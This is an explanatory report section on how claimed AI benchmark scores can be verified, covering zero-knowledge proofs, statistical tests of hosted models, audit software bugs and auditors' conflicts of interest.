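Zero-knowledge proofs require a great deal of computation, almost all of it by the developer. The 2024 paper *zkLLM* reports that its system needed up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would take about 50 hours, even if one proof could cover a whole answer. Reasoning models write answers many times longer than those zkLLM handled, and the leading models are many times larger. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their secure hardware. Nobody seems to have published a proof of a full GPQA Diamond run by a leading model, so for now this method is practical mainly for small models.

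Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's parameters first. The proof then applies to a slightly different model from the one people use.

A valid proof doesn't rule out a lucky run. A developer could easily try ten random seeds and then generate a proof for the best one. If the model's true average is 87% and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will score about 90% on average. To prevent this, the rules could require the seed to come from a public lottery draw held after the developer has committed to the model.

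The proofs are almost entirely unnecessary for an open-weight model, because rerunning the test takes much less computation. They are more useful for closed models, where readers would otherwise have to trust the developer or an auditor.

### Checking what a hosted service runs

Most people can't run a large model on their own computers, so they pay a hosting company to run it. A developer's reported score may be accurate for the original model, but the company might serve a compressed version or a different model. Comparing benchmark scores is a weak check, because a single run of GPQA Diamond would probably miss a 2-point drop. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares the text of the hosted model's answers with the text of the original model's answers.

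The tester puts the same prompts many times to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model. A formula k(a, b) then measures how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are answers from the service, the test estimates

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average over many pairs. If the two sources behave identically, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, and D is zero. In the simplest case, k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, so D is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all possible answers, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two sources give answer i. For example, if the trusted copy chooses option A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the service chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, then D = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

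To check whether chance could explain a positive result, the tester repeatedly shuffles the labels showing each answer's source and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. The paper that introduced this method tested 31 services hosting Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

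*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. On questions from GPQA and AIME 2025, the models that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. Moonshot AI has a tool for comparing how well hosting companies run its Kimi models, with an emphasis on whether the models use tools correctly.

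A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a bug or a compressed copy could also cause one. At the 5% level, the test would wrongly flag one in 20 faithful services on average. A pass only means that the test found no difference on those prompts. The method also doesn't check whether the original model's 90% score was valid.

### Mechanisms against failures

The table shows which faults in the 90% claim each method could catch.

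| Mechanism | Wrong number | Missing settings | Selective reporting | Contamination | Substituted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on downloaded weights | Yes, if the error is larger than chance | Exposes the gap but can't fill it | Skipped benchmarks, but not discarded runs | No | Only if the score changes |
| Secret questions, with an advance plan | No, because it is a different test | No | Prevents it in the new test | Yes, if the effect is large | Only if the score changes |
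| Auditor with privileged access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the records survive | Yes, with access to the training data | Yes |
| Signed files and run logs | Yes, by recounting the answers | Yes, if the log is complete | No | No | Yes, if the log is genuine |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes, if the code is public | No | Only with secret questions | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, for the steps it covers | No | No | Yes |
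| Statistical test of a hosted service | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the answers differ enough |

Selective reporting is the hardest fault to catch after the fact and the main reason to want auditors who can see a company's records. For an ordinary model card on a hub, a signed log and an occasional rerun would catch most wrong numbers and substituted models at little cost. Detecting contamination would still require testing the model on new questions.

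### Who checks the checkers

Audits can contain bugs too. Li and colleagues found several in their own software for a common type of audit, which alters benchmark questions and checks that scores change only when they should. For example, an auditor might label GPQA Diamond's options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. If the score stayed at 90%, the auditor would conclude that the labels didn't matter. But on two benchmarks, one part of Li and colleagues' program still used the old text, so the model never received the new labels and its scores could not have changed, however sensitive it was to them.

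On a test of social stereotypes, a Mistral model scored 0.99, which looked like almost perfect fairness. The program treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so the score meant nearly the opposite. The researchers also introduced a new bug while fixing an old one. The repaired program looked for two specific words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens, and when it found neither, it gave a default answer. They discovered this only when they looked at the probabilities behind the scores.

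Li and colleagues then applied six checks to ten combinations of model and benchmark. None could qualify as confirmed, because a combination had to pass all six checks and they had not fully implemented two of them. Their study covers only two small models and five benchmarks, so it shows that such bugs happen but not how often. They ask auditors to publish every bug they find, its effect on the results, and whether an earlier fix introduced it.

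Readers also need to know who the auditor is. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive), on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. The lowest average, 0.15, was for information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid and whether they had conflicts of interest. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any of this information, and it was mostly about people hired for comparison with the models. The seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and government institutes scored zero on this item. These evaluators may have had no conflicts, but readers couldn't tell from the reports. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would become out of date.

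Rules don't help much so far. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information about the auditor's selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and only two for information about the auditor's access and resources. There is also little evidence about which rules improve audits. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) presents requirements for testing AI systems' robustness that practitioners endorsed, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has shown that they improve a real audit.

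### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a few large clients has a strong reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can result. The problem could be worse in AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Illinois will forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor might still soften a report in the hope of getting next year's contract.

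Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

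The best evidence that how auditors are paid matters comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Still, a similar fund for AI audits, with developers paying in and someone else assigning the auditors, seems well worth trying.

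An evaluator that accepts no payment from a developer still has a reason to be lenient if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Those employees may want more scrutiny of their employers, but they also have a stake in the industry.

### Tests of checking at scale

The ICML challenge showed that agents can check thousands of papers in less than three weeks, but it did not show how many of their verdicts were right. To find out, researchers could take 120 model cards whose scores they had carefully confirmed and plant one fault in each of 60. They might change a number, swap the model for a compressed version or use majority voting without disclosing it. The checkers would not know which cards had faults. If they caught about 80% of the faults, the margin of error on that rate would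 be roughly 10 percentage points.

The rate of false alarms matters just as much. Suppose 10% of a hub's scores are seriously wrong, and an automated checker catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the accurate ones. In 1,000 scores, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 45, so more than a third of its flags would be false. If only 2% of the scores were wrong, about three quarters of its flags would be false. A checker with those error rates could still help choose which scores a person should examine, but a hub shouldn't publish its results without a second check.

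Checking should also make developers more careful. A hub could test this by telling a random half of its developers that it will rerun their next evaluations and publish the results, then rerunning evaluations from both halves. If 30% of scores failed to reproduce in the unwarned group and 15% in the warned group, about 120 developers per group would be enough to detect the difference. The hub should also count how many scores each group published, because some developers might report nothing after the warning.
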